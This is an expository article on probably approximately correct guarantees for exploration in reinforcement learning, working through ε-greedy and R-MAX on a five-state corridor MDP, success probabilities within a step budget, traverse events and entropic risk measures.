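# Probably approximately correct guarantees for exploration: success within a step budget, sample complexity and regret

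## Learning to act in an unknown environment

Probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees for exploration are mathematical statements about how reliably a learning agent finds good behaviour in an environment it does not know in advance, and how much experience it needs or reward it loses in the process. They belong to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by taking actions and observing the rewards that follow. Most of this theory dates from the 1990s onwards. The phrase "probably approximately correct" goes back to an older idea, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 for learning from examples. Several different guarantees now have similar names, and an agent can satisfy one while failing another.

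### A corridor with two rewards

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each move. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Zhang, Tang and Yao (2016), in *Success Probability of Exploration*, describe a small MDP that many researchers use as a benchmark. It is a corridor of five states in which the agent starts in state 1 and has two actions, "forward" and "back". In states 1 to 4, "forward" moves the agent one state on with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. "Back" returns it to state 1 from any state. Going forward in state 5 gives a reward of 1 and, in one common version, keeps the agent in state 5, where it can earn the reward again. Going back in state 1 gives 0.1,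 and all other moves give nothing. A corridor MDP like this, with a large reward at the far end and a small distracting one at the start, is called a chain.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a policy π in a state s is the reward an agent can expect to accumulate by starting in s and following π. Since an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, theorists often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

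V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

With γ = 0.9, always going forward has a value of 5.94 from state 1, and always going back has a value of 1. With γ = 0.5, going back is better, at 0.2 against 0.08 for going forward, because the large reward is too far away to count for much. The discount factor determines how far ahead the agent has to look. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) shows that the first (1/(1−γ)) · ln(R_max/(ε(1−γ))) steps contain all but ε of any policy's value, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For the corridor with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 47 steps.

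In other problems, the agent acts in episodes of a fixed number of steps H, starting again after each one. The value of a policy is the expected undiscounted sum of rewards in one episode. In the corridor, always going forward earns an average of 0.41 in a five-step episode, less than the 0.5 from always going back. In a ten-step episode, going forward earns an average of 5.0 and going back earns 1.0.

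Learning to act is difficult because the agent does not know all the probabilities and rewards. If it did, it could compute the best policy without taking a step, by working backwards from the last decision to the first.

### Data that depend on the learner

A learning agent has to estimate the MDP from its own experience, and its choices determine what it experiences. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) point out in *R-max* that, without prior knowledge, an agent cannot conclude that an action is good unless it also tries the alternatives and compares the outcomes.

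An agent that always takes the action with the highest average reward so far, without exploring, can get stuck on a worse action. For example, one action might give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while a second always gives 0.5. If the agent tries each once, the better action gives 0 in 40 percent of runs. The agent then never tries it again, so its average stays at 0. *Efficient Exploration*, a set of lecture notes from the Technion in Israel, concludes more generally that a purely greedy agent has a positive probability of losing reward at a constant rate forever.

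The same thing happens in the corridor, even without bad luck. An agent that has never collected the reward in state 5 has received no reward for "forward" and 0.1 for "back". Staying in state 1 is the right decision on that evidence, and the agent will gather no contrary evidence as long as it stays there.

So the agent must sometimes take actions that look worse than the best one it knows. An exploration strategy is a rule for choosing actions during learning, based on everything observed so far. Kearns and Singh note that too little exploration can keep the agent from ever reaching optimal behaviour, while too much delays the reward that exploration is meant to bring.

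### Random actions

The simplest remedy is called ε-greedy. At each step the agent takes the action that currently looks best, except that with some small probability it picks an action uniformly at random. (The ε in the name is this rate of random actions. It has no connection with the accuracy ε that appears everywhere else in the theory.)

Random actions guarantee that the agent eventually tries everything, but in a chain this can take a very long time. Suppose an agent in the five-state corridor acts randomly at a rate of 0.1 and has come to rate "back" as the better action in states 1 to 4. It now chooses forward only through random actions, on 5 percent of its steps, and only four in five of those choices move it on. Once it has left state 1, its chance of advancing another state before it next goes back is 0.04/0.99, or about 1 in 25, and it has to do so three times in a row to reach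 state 5. The expected wait before it first sees state 5 is about 395,000 steps. Every further state multiplies the wait by nearly 25, so the expected wait in a corridor of ten states is about 3.7 trillion steps.

Without slips, if the agent goes forward with probability p at each step and any other action sends it back to the start, it takes N forward steps in a row with probability p^N. The Technion notes give the expected number of attempts as (1/p)^N. Steven Whitehead proved a similar result in 1991 for ε-greedy agents that use Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action in each state. Raising the rate of random actions does not help enough. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a "combination lock" with two actions per state, in which a single wrong action rules out any reward for the episode. An agent that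 chooses uniformly at random takes all H correct actions with probability 2^−H, so it needs on the order of 2^H episodes, or about a billion for H = 30.

Korkmaz (2026), in *Counteractive RL*, lists ε-greedy as still the common choice in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks estimate the values. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, offer an explanation of why it so often works. The agent can abandon a poor policy once it finds any better one, even if that one isn't optimal, and this is easy if a better policy lies close to what the agent already does. They measure this with a quantity α. For each alternative policy, they divide its gain in value over the current policy by √c, where c bounds how many times rarer any state-action pair becomes under ε-greedy exploration than under the two policies.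 α is the largest result over all alternatives, and the number of episodes that the agent spends on poor policies grows as 1/α².

If each state of the corridor gave a slightly larger reward than the one before, a single random step forward would reveal an improvement, so c would be small and ε-greedy would do well. In the actual corridor, the agent finds an improvement only after a long run of random steps forward. In the worst case, c grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so ε-greedy again takes exponentially long to learn.

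### Optimism and the R-MAX rule

The alternative is to assume that actions the agent has seldom tried are good. Researchers had used this "optimism in the face of uncertainty" as a rule of thumb for years before Brafman and Tennenholtz formally justified it with their algorithm R-MAX. The agent keeps a complete model of the MDP from the first step, in which every action in every state initially gives the largest possible reward. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the assumed entry with the observed frequencies and recomputes the policy.

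The proof considers two cases. In the first, the policy that is best in the fictitious model keeps the agent among entries it has already estimated well. The model is then accurate for the entries the agent visits, and since it overrates all the others, the policy must be close to optimal in the real environment too. Otherwise, the policy has a fair chance of leading the agent to an entry it has rarely tried, where it learns something new. There are finitely many entries and each needs a limited number of tries, so the learning phases must end. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that the total number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem.

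Zhang and colleagues strip the idea down to a rule with a single parameter m:

- In a state where the agent has tried some action fewer than m times, it takes that action, choosing at random if there are several.
- In a state where it has tried every action m times, it heads for the nearest state where it has not.
- When no such state is left among those it has visited, it stops exploring and follows the policy that is best according to its estimates.

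The agent tries every action in every state m times before it trusts its estimates. In the five-state corridor with m = 10, this takes about 190 steps on average, including the walks back up the corridor. The ε-greedy agent took 395,000 steps to reach state 5 for the first time.

The proof in *R-max* requires m, the number of tries of each action, to be at least (4NTR_max/ε)³, where N is the number of states and T is the number of steps a good policy needs before its average reward settles. For the corridor with ε = 0.1, T is about 50 and the formula gives roughly a trillion. Zhang and colleagues observe that practitioners usually set m between 10 and 20. Optimism also needs a count for every pair of state and action. When the states are images, there are far too many pairs for a table, and Korkmaz points out that the substitutes require extra neural networks to estimate the counts. This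 difficulty is one reason ε-greedy is still used.

### Probably approximately correct

None of these strategies is certain to succeed. Their guarantees take the form that Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave for learning from examples. His learner receives examples of a concept, drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution, and must produce a program that recognises the concept. Valiant requires that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the program miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples, and that the running time be polynomial in h and in the size of the problem. He used h for both bounds but remarked that two parameters would be more precise, and later authors separated them. The accuracy ε limits how far from perfect the result may be ("approximately correct"), and the failure probability δ limits how often the learner may miss that target ("probably").

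Valiant illustrates the two allowances, ε and δ, with an urn of marbles. Someone draws marbles at random to find out which types the urn contains. Almost any sample of reasonable size will miss a type that makes up a millionth of the urn, so ε allows the learner to miss rare types. Any finite sample can also be unrepresentative, since every draw might happen to produce the same type, so δ allows the learner a small probability of failure. Valiant proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough for an urn with S types when ε and δ are both 1/h. With five types and h = 100, fewer than 2,000 draws give a 99 percent probability that any types missed together make up less than 1 percent of the urn.

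In an MDP, the requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent ends with a policy whose value is within ε of the best. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, any policy worth at least 5.44 from state 1 meets it. δ cannot be zero here either, because there is a probability of about one in ten million that ten attempts to leave state 1 all fail. But if the agent knew that its moves never slipped, it could find the best policy by trying each action once, and both ε and δ could be zero.

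Valiant's learner is tested on the same distribution that supplied its examples, so whatever it rarely saw in training will rarely matter afterwards. This does not hold in an MDP, because the agent's behaviour shapes the distribution, and the optimal policy may spend nearly all its time in states the agent has hardly seen. An agent that stays around state 1, for example, almost never sees state 5, where the optimal policy spends most of its time. A hundred thousand more observations of state 1 would not help, so the number of observations alone is a poor measure of how much the agent has learned.

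Valiant also allowed some learners to query an oracle about any case they chose. An agent in an MDP has less control because it chooses its action but not its state. To learn about a particular state, it must first reach that state through its own actions, and one wrong action can lead to a region from which there is no quick way back. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter's early PAC analysis of 1994 avoided this problem by letting the agent reset to a start state at will, an ability that Kearns and Singh did not assume.

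### Two questions for an evaluator

An agent may be judged by how good its final policy is or by how well it performs while learning. Kaufmann's *Regret versus Sample Complexity* uses a clinical study as an example. Doctors may want to identify the best treatment as quickly as possible for later patients, or they may want to cure as many patients in the study as possible. The first aim leads to measures such as the probability of having a near-optimal policy after a fixed number of steps. The second leads to measures such as regret, the total reward lost compared with an optimal policy.

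The answers differ in the corridor. With m = 10, the R-MAX rule collects a total reward of about 11 during its roughly 190 steps of exploration. An agent that never leaves state 1 collects 19 in the same time, and one that followed the optimal policy from the start would collect about 185. R-MAX has earned the least of the three by then, but it has almost certainly found the optimal policy, while the agent in state 1 has learned nothing that would ever make it leave.

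## What counts as success, and the probability of reaching it within a step budget

The R-MAX agent in the corridor "almost certainly" finds the optimal policy in its 190 or so steps. Zhang and colleagues turn statements like this into a number. They call a run an ε-success if the policy π that the agent outputs at the end satisfies

V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε for every state s,

where V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. A strict success is the special case ε = 0, in which the output policy has to be optimal everywhere. The success probability is

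P(ε-success | M, A(θ), τ),

where M is the MDP, A is the exploration strategy, θ stands for the strategy's parameters and τ is the step budget.

Everything to the right of the bar is fixed before the run begins. M includes the start state, transition probabilities and rewards, which are the same in every run. The strategy and its parameters do not change either. For the R-MAX rule, θ is the number m. The budget τ counts every observation because the agent receives exactly one per step. If one kind of observation takes four times the resources of an ordinary one, Zhang and colleagues add three dummy steps after it so that τ counts it as four.

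Runs differ only by chance. The agent may slip when it goes forward. Rewards may vary too, although Zhang and colleagues assume that a given transition always gives the same reward. The R-MAX rule breaks ties between actions at random, and the planner (the part that computes a policy from the estimates) does the same between policies that look equally good. These chance events determine the estimates, which determine the output policy. The success probability is the share of runs that succeed if someone repeats the same experiment endlessly. Without any randomness, all runs would be identical and the probability would be 0 or 1.

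A PAC guarantee ensures that the probability of success within the step budget is at least 1 − δ for every MDP in some class. Zhang and colleagues want the actual probability for one particular MDP. They also let the user replace the ε-optimal policies with any other set of acceptable policies, since practitioners often know which policies they would accept but not the corresponding ε.

### Two arms

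The simplest example has one state and two actions. Theorists call such a problem a bandit and its actions arms, after the slot machine. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5; otherwise the reward is 0. The agent pulls both arms equally often and then outputs the one with the higher average reward. If value means expected reward per pull, the worse arm's value is 0.1 lower than the better arm's. With ε = 0.1, either arm counts as a success, so the agent can succeed without pulling an arm at all. With any smaller ε, it has to output the better arm.

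After τ pulls, half of them on each arm, the difference between the two averages has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of (0.6 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.5)/(τ/2), which is 0.98/τ. The agent succeeds if the difference comes out positive. By the normal approximation, this has probability

P(success) ≈ Φ(0.1 · √(τ/0.98)) ≈ Φ(0.101 · √τ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. After 100 pulls the success probability is Φ(1.01), or about 0.84. After 400 it is Φ(2.02), or about 0.98.

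Solving the same curve for τ gives the budget needed for a chosen success probability, τ ≈ 98z², where Φ(z) equals that probability. The agent needs about 161 pulls for a success probability of 0.9, 265 for 0.95, 530 for 0.99 and 936 for 0.999. Zhang and colleagues set parameters this way. For each value of θ, they find the budget at which the failure probability drops to δ, then choose the θ with the smallest budget.

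This works well if the curve keeps rising towards 1, but some curves level off below it. With the R-MAX rule and m = 1 in the corridor, the agent tries "forward" once in state 1, and in 20 percent of runs it slips and stays there. It then estimates that "forward" always leaves it in state 1, has nothing left to explore, and goes back forever, so its success probability stays at or below 0.8 for every budget. To reach 0.95, the user has to raise m.

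### Near-optimal from where?

A bandit has only one state, but in a larger MDP a policy can be excellent from one state and poor from another. Theorists have disagreed about which states should count when judging success.

Fiechter (1994), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, requires only that the agent output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected value from the start state is within ε of the best. Kearns and Singh, whose agent cannot reset, ask for a policy that is near-optimal from some state the agent has reached. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, compares the value of the learning algorithm itself, given its history so far, with the optimal value from the current state at each step along the agent's actual path. He counts the steps at which the algorithm falls short by more than ε. He points out that a small count shows only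 that the agent acts well in the states "it happens to visit", not that it has a near-optimal policy from every state.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, it makes no difference whether a policy is judged from the start state alone or from every state. The path from state 1 to the large reward passes through all five states, so a policy that takes the wrong action in any of them is worth at most 1 from state 1, compared with 5.94 for the optimal policy. For any ε below 4.94, a policy that passes Fiechter's test therefore also passes that of Zhang and colleagues.

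We now add a pit, which the agent falls into with a probability of one in a million when it goes forward in state 1. This probability comes out of its chance of staying put. In the pit, "back" returns the agent to state 1, "forward" leaves it where it is, and neither gives any reward. The optimal policy chooses "back" in the pit, so its value from there is 0.9 · 5.94 = 5.35. A policy that chooses "forward" in the pit never leaves, so its value from there is 0.

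An agent's output policy might be right in all five corridor states and wrong in the pit. On average the agent needs 1.25 tries to leave state 1, so it falls into the pit with a probability of about 0.00000125. The mistake therefore lowers its value from state 1 by less than 0.00001, and it passes Fiechter's test with any reasonable ε. On nearly every run it never enters the pit, so Kakade's criterion counts no mistakes there either. But the policy's value in the pit is 5.35 below the optimum, so the run fails under the definition of Zhang and colleagues for any ε below 5.35.

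With m = 10, the R-MAX rule tries "forward" in state 1 about 51 times, so only about one run in 20,000 enters the pit. Zhang and colleagues assume that the planner never outputs an action the agent has not tried, so a run that misses the pit cannot succeed. The success probability is therefore at most about 0.00005, even though the agent would earn nearly the maximum reward. A larger budget doesn't help, because once the agent has finished exploring, it stays in state 5 and collects the reward there. If the planner could guess in states the agent has never seen, the success probability would rise to about one half, but only because the planner would be choosing at random between the two actions in the pit.

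Requiring near-optimality in every state makes sense when every state matters or when the agent may later have to start anywhere, but less so when the agent will always start from the same place. Zhang and colleagues themselves relax the requirement in one of their examples, a maze with traps in which about half of the possible positions lie off the best route. They reduce the maze to a chain along that route and ignore the other positions because, they argue, those hardly affect the agent's chance of finding the optimal policy.

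The requirement is also easier to meet when the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state, because it can then sample the pit as easily as state 1. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) assume such a simulator and also require the output policy to be within ε of optimal in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ.

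### Is it the strictest notion?

Zhang and colleagues say that their notion of optimality is "mathematically stronger" than Fiechter's and Kakade's, since an ε-success is always ε-optimal in the other two senses but the converse can fail. They are right about Fiechter's. An ε-success requires near-optimality from every state, including the start state, so its probability can never exceed the probability of being near-optimal from the start, provided that ε and the definition of value are the same.

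The comparison with Kakade holds only in part. Strehl and Littman (2005) explain in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation* that Kakade evaluates the behaviour of the learning algorithm, not a separate policy that it outputs. An agent can behave badly throughout and still output an excellent policy. Suppose an agent in the original corridor tosses a coin at every step to choose between "forward" and "back". It reaches state 5 fairly often, so after enough steps its estimates are good and it outputs the optimal policy in almost every run. But its own behaviour is worth only 0.42 from state 1, where the optimum is 5.94, and 1.26 from state 5, where the optimum is 10. With ε = 0.5, every step it takes counts as a mistake in Kakade's sense.

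If a run is an ε-success and the agent then stops exploring and follows its output policy, it is near-optimal from every state it visits from then on, but the definition doesn't limit its mistakes before that. Neither Kakade's guarantee nor that of Zhang and colleagues implies the other, because the agent with the pit can satisfy Kakade's and fail theirs, while the coin-tossing agent does the opposite. The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues is the strictest of the three only as a test of a finished policy.

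### Near-optimal by which value?

So far, a policy's value has meant its expected reward. Someone who fears bad outcomes may prefer a lower average reward with less variation, in which case different policies count as successes.

One common way to express this is the entropic risk measure. For a policy whose total reward R varies from run to run, it replaces the average with

V_β = (1/β) · ln E[e^(βR)],

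where β sets the attitude to risk. As β approaches 0, V_β approaches the ordinary expectation. A negative β gives extra weight to bad outcomes and a positive β to good ones. (Bahrami and colleagues use the opposite sign and remark that there is no consensus on it.)

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while a second always gives 0.5. The first arm has the higher expected reward, 0.6 against 0.5. At β = −2, however, its entropic value is only 0.37, while the second arm's is still 0.5. The second arm has the higher entropic value whenever β is below ln(4/9), or about −0.81. If an agent outputs the first arm in 98 percent of runs and ε is 0.05, its success probability is 0.98 for a user who cares about the average and 0.02 for a user with β = −2.

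Marthe, Bounan and colleagues prove in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) that this pattern is general in MDPs with a fixed number of steps. As β varies, the optimal policy changes only at certain breakpoints, so a finite set of policies covers every attitude to risk. In an MDP with randomly drawn rewards and transitions, a breakpoint almost always changes the best action in just one state at one time step. A small change in β therefore usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but near a breakpoint it can turn a strict success into a failure.

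The choice of β also affects how much the agent has to learn. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study an agent that acts in episodes and decides for itself when to stop. Like Fiechter, they require its policy to be within ε of the best from the start state with probability at least 1 − δ, but they measure value by V_β. They prove that in the hardest cases, for small ε, the number of episodes has to grow as

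(S·A·H/ε²) · e^(|β|G) · ln(1/δ)

apart from factors that depend only on β. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode and G is the largest total reward that an episode can produce. Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI, matches this up to logarithmic factors. With |β| = 1 and G = 10, the exponential factor is about 22,000. As β approaches 0, the whole bound returns to the usual one for expected reward, which grows as S·A·H³/ε².

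The exponential factor arises because rare outcomes can dominate the entropic value. Suppose a policy earns 10 in every episode except one in a million, when it falls into a pit and earns nothing. Its expected reward is 9.99999. Its entropic value is 9.98 at β = −1 but only 6.9 at β = −2. At β = −2 the pit greatly lowers the value, even from the start state, and an agent can't discover this without seeing the pit or knowing about it beforehand. The proof by Essakine and Vernade uses MDPs in which the decisive outcome has a probability of roughly e^(−|β|H), which an agent needs a huge number of episodes to estimate.

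Another experiment tested Entropic-BPI on a small MDP where a "safe" action moves the agent one state closer to the goal and a "risky" action lets it take shortcuts that can end in permanent failure. The experiment used values of β from 2.5 to 4.5, with 15 runs at each setting. Raising β makes the agent more risk-seeking. As β increased, the average number of episodes before stopping grew roughly exponentially. The learned policy also changed until β reached about 3.5, then stayed the same.

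A simulator does not remove the exponential factor. In discounted MDPs, Bahrami and colleagues apply the entropic measure at every step instead of once to the total reward. Earlier work had shown that a learner with a simulator needs a number of samples that grows at least as e^(|β|/(1−γ)), but the best algorithm's guarantee was of order e^(2|β|/(1−γ)). Bahrami and colleagues prove that the smaller exponent is enough. With γ = 0.9 and |β| = 1, this reduces the exponential factor from about 485 million to 22,000.

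### What the success probability leaves out

A success probability describes the policy at the end of the run, not the rewards along the way. In the two-armed example, an agent that makes 400 pulls uses 200 of them on the worse arm and gives up an expected reward of 20, whether or not it ends up choosing the right arm. Strehl and Littman introduced a measure of such losses called average loss, which can be large even when a run is a strict success. The loss at each step is the optimal value from the current state minus the discounted reward that the agent actually collects from then until the end of the run, and these losses are averaged over all steps.

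The success probability is also a poor guide to how strong the evidence is in a particular run. Suppose an agent has pulled each of two arms 50 times. In one run the first arm gives a reward 33 times and the second 22 times, and in another run they give rewards 28 and 27 times. The agent outputs the first arm in both runs, and the procedure's success probability is 0.84 in both, because it is an average over all the data the agent might have seen. But the evidence that the first arm is better is much stronger in the first run.

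For an individual run, Bayesian statistics gives the posterior probability that the chosen arm is the better one, given the data. This requires a prior, which describes what one believed before seeing any data. Suppose the observer knows that one arm pays with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and considers each equally likely to be the better one. If both arms have been pulled the same number of times and the first has paid d more times than the second, the odds that the first is better are 1.5^d to 1. The posterior probability is therefore 0.99 in the first run, where d is 11, and 0.6 in the second, where d is 1.

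The success probability is an average over the data that a fixed MDP could produce, while the posterior probability is calculated from the observed data by averaging over the MDPs that the observer considers possible. In this symmetrical example, the posterior probability of the chosen arm averages 0.84 over many runs of 100 pulls, in agreement with the success probability. The two can differ when the prior doesn't match the real environment.

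Researchers in ranking and selection, the study of how to find the best of several simulated alternatives, use both kinds. *Ranking and Selection* (2014) defines the probability of a correct selection given the observed data, and allows the selected alternative to be slightly worse than the best, much as ε does. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) presents a procedure that weighs the cost of further samples against the cost of a wrong choice. It computes the posterior probability of error at stopping. This probability is lower in runs that stop early, because the procedure requires stronger evidence when it has few samples. The paper makes no specific claim about how often the procedure would err over repeated runs in a fixed environment.

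A success probability can still help someone decide what to do after a run that has clearly failed. If the probability was high, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to bad luck and advise running the same experiment again. If it was low but would rise with more steps, they advise letting the agent continue. If a different θ would raise it, they suggest changing θ and starting over. If nothing within reason would raise it, they recommend reconsidering how the problem represents its states and actions. This advice assumes that one can tell when a run has failed, which the success probability alone does not show.

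A high success probability also doesn't mean that the exploration was safe. In the maze of Zhang and colleagues, a move succeeds half the time and a trap sends the agent back to the start. With m = 10, the R-MAX rule tries each move that leads into a trap at least ten times from any position it has fully explored, and about half of those attempts land the agent in the trap. In a simulation, the agent only has to walk further. With a real robot, the first fall might destroy it. The definition of success treats the two cases alike as long as the final policy avoids the traps.

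Choosing a risk-averse value for the final policy does not solve this problem. Entropic-BPI follows optimistic estimates while it learns, even when β is negative, so it can take a dangerous shortcut repeatedly until it has enough evidence to output a policy that never takes it.

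## Splitting the success probability over policies and events

A success probability is hard to calculate directly because it depends on every chance event in a run. Zhang and colleagues first split it into the probabilities of outputting each policy that would count as a success, which they add up. They then split each of these into the chance that the agent tries all of the policy's actions and the chance that it then prefers this policy to the others. On a chain, both parts have formulas that a user can evaluate before the agent starts.

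### A sum over acceptable policies

The planner outputs exactly one policy per run, so a run can't end with two different ones. The probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add up, which gives

P(ε-success) = Σ P(output is π),

where the sum runs over all policies π that are within ε of optimal in every state. The accuracy ε decides which policies enter the sum and has no effect on the terms themselves.

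Suppose we raise the reward for going back in state 1 of the corridor from 0.1 to 0.58. With γ = 0.9, always going back is now worth 5.80 from state 1, only slightly less than the 5.94 for always going forward. The R-MAX rule with m = 10 then outputs the always-forward policy in about 84 percent of runs, as calculated below. In nearly all other runs it outputs a policy that goes back in state 1 and forward everywhere else. Only the first policy is acceptable with ε = 0.1, so the success probability is about 0.84, but both are acceptable with ε = 0.2, which raises the probability to almost 1.

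The sum is exact, whereas the union bounds in worst-case proofs give only an upper limit because they add the probabilities of bad events that may overlap. The sum can have many terms, since a chain of n states with two actions has 2^n policies, which is 32 for the corridor and over a trillion for a chain of 40 states.

Most of these terms are zero. A policy that goes forward in one state and back in the next either bounces between the two forever or takes longer to return to the start. Some other policy beats it whatever the agent's estimates are, so the planner never outputs it. This leaves the policies that go back in the first k states and forward in all later ones, with k from 0 to n. The corridor has six such policies and the 40-state chain has 41.

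### Traverse events

To output a policy, the agent needs some experience of the actions in it. Zhang and colleagues define the traverse event of a policy π as the event that the agent has tried the action π(s) at least once in every state s. By the law of total probability,

P(output is π) = P(output is π | traverse) · P(traverse) + P(output is π | no traverse) · P(no traverse).

If the planner never outputs an action that the agent hasn't tried, the second product is zero. Putting what remains into the sum gives

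P(ε-success) = Σ P(output is π | traverse of π) · P(traverse of π).

Only these products sum to a valid probability. A single run can complete the traverse events of many policies, so the traverse probabilities alone can sum to far more than 1.

The probability of outputting a policy can't exceed the policy's traverse probability, however good the planner is. In the corridor with the pit, the R-MAX rule enters the pit in only about one run in 20,000, and this low traverse probability makes its success probability so low. The same limit explains much of ε-greedy's weakness. The ε-greedy agent that needs about 395,000 steps on average to reach state 5 of the original corridor gets there within a budget of 10,000 steps in only about 2.5 percent of runs, so its success probability can't be higher than that.

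### Two assumptions about the planner

Zhang and colleagues first assume that the planner outputs exactly one policy with the highest estimated value in every state, choosing uniformly at random if several tie. The sum is valid as long as the planner outputs exactly one policy. If it returned all the policies that look equally good, a single run could count towards several terms, and the sum could exceed the true probability. If it output one policy without maximising the estimated value, the sum would still be valid, but the formulas for its terms would no longer apply.

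For a continuous set of policies, an integral over a probability density has to replace the sum over policies. Suppose a policy is a steering angle, and the planner's output is normally distributed around the best angle with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If any angle within 2 degrees of the best is acceptable, the success probability is 0.95, even though each single angle has probability zero. The traverse event also fails, because the agent has almost certainly never tried the exact angle it outputs. The user could divide the angles into a finite number of intervals, but would then have to choose their width.

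The second assumption is that the planner never outputs an untried action. R-MAX violates this while it explores, because it assigns untried actions the largest possible reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore end exploration with a separate planning step that uses only what the agent has observed.

Prior knowledge can also break this assumption. Suppose the agent knows that one of the two arms gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but not which is which. It picks an arm at random, pulls it 100 times and outputs it if the average reward is above 0.55; otherwise it outputs the other arm. The agent is right in about 84 percent of runs. The formula counts only the runs in which it pulled the better arm and kept it, which gives 0.5 · 0.82, or 0.41. It misses the runs in which the agent correctly outputs the better arm without ever pulling it. When the second assumption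 fails, the formula gives only a lower bound on the success probability.

Generalisation has a similar effect. An agent that treats two states as the same can output an action in one because it worked in the other. Zhang and colleagues account for this by changing the MDP. For an agent that divides a level of the video game *Super Mario World* into seven horizontal zones, they model the level as a chain of seven states, one per zone. The agent then has to try the right action once in each zone rather than at every position on the screen. This works if an action has roughly the same effect at every position in a zone.

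### The probability of reaching the end of a chain

Zhang and colleagues work out the formulas for four types of chain, which differ in two ways. A wrong action sends the agent back either one state or to the start. The action that collects the large reward either leaves the agent at the goal, where it can collect again, or returns it to the start. In the corridor, a wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and the agent can collect the large reward repeatedly without leaving the goal.

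Under the R-MAX rule, whether the agent completes a traverse depends on whether it reaches the last state. In each state i before the last, it tries "forward" m times. If at least one try succeeds, the agent discovers the next state and later returns to finish exploring it. If all m fail, it concludes that "forward" leads nowhere and never tries it there again. With a probability p_i that a single try succeeds, all m fail with probability (1 − p_i)^m. The agent has to get past all n − 1 states, so at the end of exploration

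P(traverse) = [1 − (1 − p₁)^m] · [1 − (1 − p₂)^m] · … · [1 − (1 − p_{n−1})^m].

In the corridor with m = 1, this is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. With m = 10 it is 0.9999996.

Longer chains with less reliable moves are harder to traverse. With p = 0.3 and m = 10, the agent gets past each state with probability 0.972, so it traverses a chain of 10 states with probability 0.77, 40 states with probability 0.33 and 60 states with probability 0.18. To reach 0.95 in the chain of 40 states, the user has to raise m to 19, which gives 0.957, since m = 18 gives 0.938.

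The failure probability is roughly (n − 1)(1 − p)^m when it is small, so the required number of tries per action, m, grows only logarithmically with the length of the chain. At p = 0.3, doubling the length adds about two tries per action.

The formula requires the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, and errors in them can change the result a lot. If the user sets m = 19 because they believe p is 0.3, but it is really 0.2, the traverse probability is 0.57, not 0.957. A user who knows only that p is at least 0.2 can plan for that value and set m to 30. This is safe because the traverse probability rises with p, but the agent explores more than necessary if p is 0.3.

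### How many steps exploration takes

The traverse probability depends on m and p but not on how far a wrong action sets the agent back, which heavily affects the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues derive the expected number of visits to each state by equating the number of times the agent enters the state with the number of times it acts there.

Suppose a wrong action moves the agent back one state and the agent can collect the reward repeatedly at the goal. The agent tries "back" m times in every state. Each try in state i + 1 returns it to state i, so it has to move forward out of state i about m + 1 times, once to first reach state i + 1 and m times to return. Each successful move forward takes 1/p tries on average, so the agent tries "forward" about (m + 1)/p times in state i. It also collects the reward m times at the goal.

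If a wrong action sends the agent to the start, every "back" from any of the n − i later states makes it pass through state i again. It therefore needs (n − i)m + 1 successful moves out of state i. For the corridor with m = 10, these counts add up to the 190 steps given earlier.

For a chain of 40 states with p = 0.3 and m = 19, the expected number of steps in runs that complete the traverse is as follows.

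| Wrong action sends the agent | After the large reward, the agent | Successful moves out of state i | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| back one state | stays at the goal | m + 1 | 3,400 |
| to the start | stays at the goal | (n − i)m + 1 | 50,300 |
| back one state | returns to the start | 2m | 5,700 |
| to the start | returns to the start | (n − i + 1)m | 52,600 |

All four chains have a traverse probability of 0.957. For the chain in the second row, the cautious choice of m = 30 would require about 79,000 steps instead of 50,300.

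These are averages, whereas the success probability is defined for a fixed budget τ. The formulas describe the moment when exploration ends, which varies from run to run. If the budget runs out before then, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the results for a smaller m as an approximation.

The total number of steps varies little between runs in these chains. If each state needs the number of successful moves in the table, the standard deviation of the total is about 80 steps in the first chain and 340 in the second. A budget of 3,600 steps in the first or 51,100 in the second is then enough in about 99 percent of the runs that complete the traverse. The probability of completing the traverse and finishing exploration within the budget is about 0.947. In other MDPs the total may vary much more, and the averages would then be a poor guide to a fixed budget.

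Most of these steps have little to do with finding the best policy. An agent that always went forward would reach the last of the 40 states after 130 steps on average. The R-MAX rule takes so much longer because it also tests "back" 19 times in every state and has to move forward again each time. These tests are unnecessary here, but that can't be determined beforehand.

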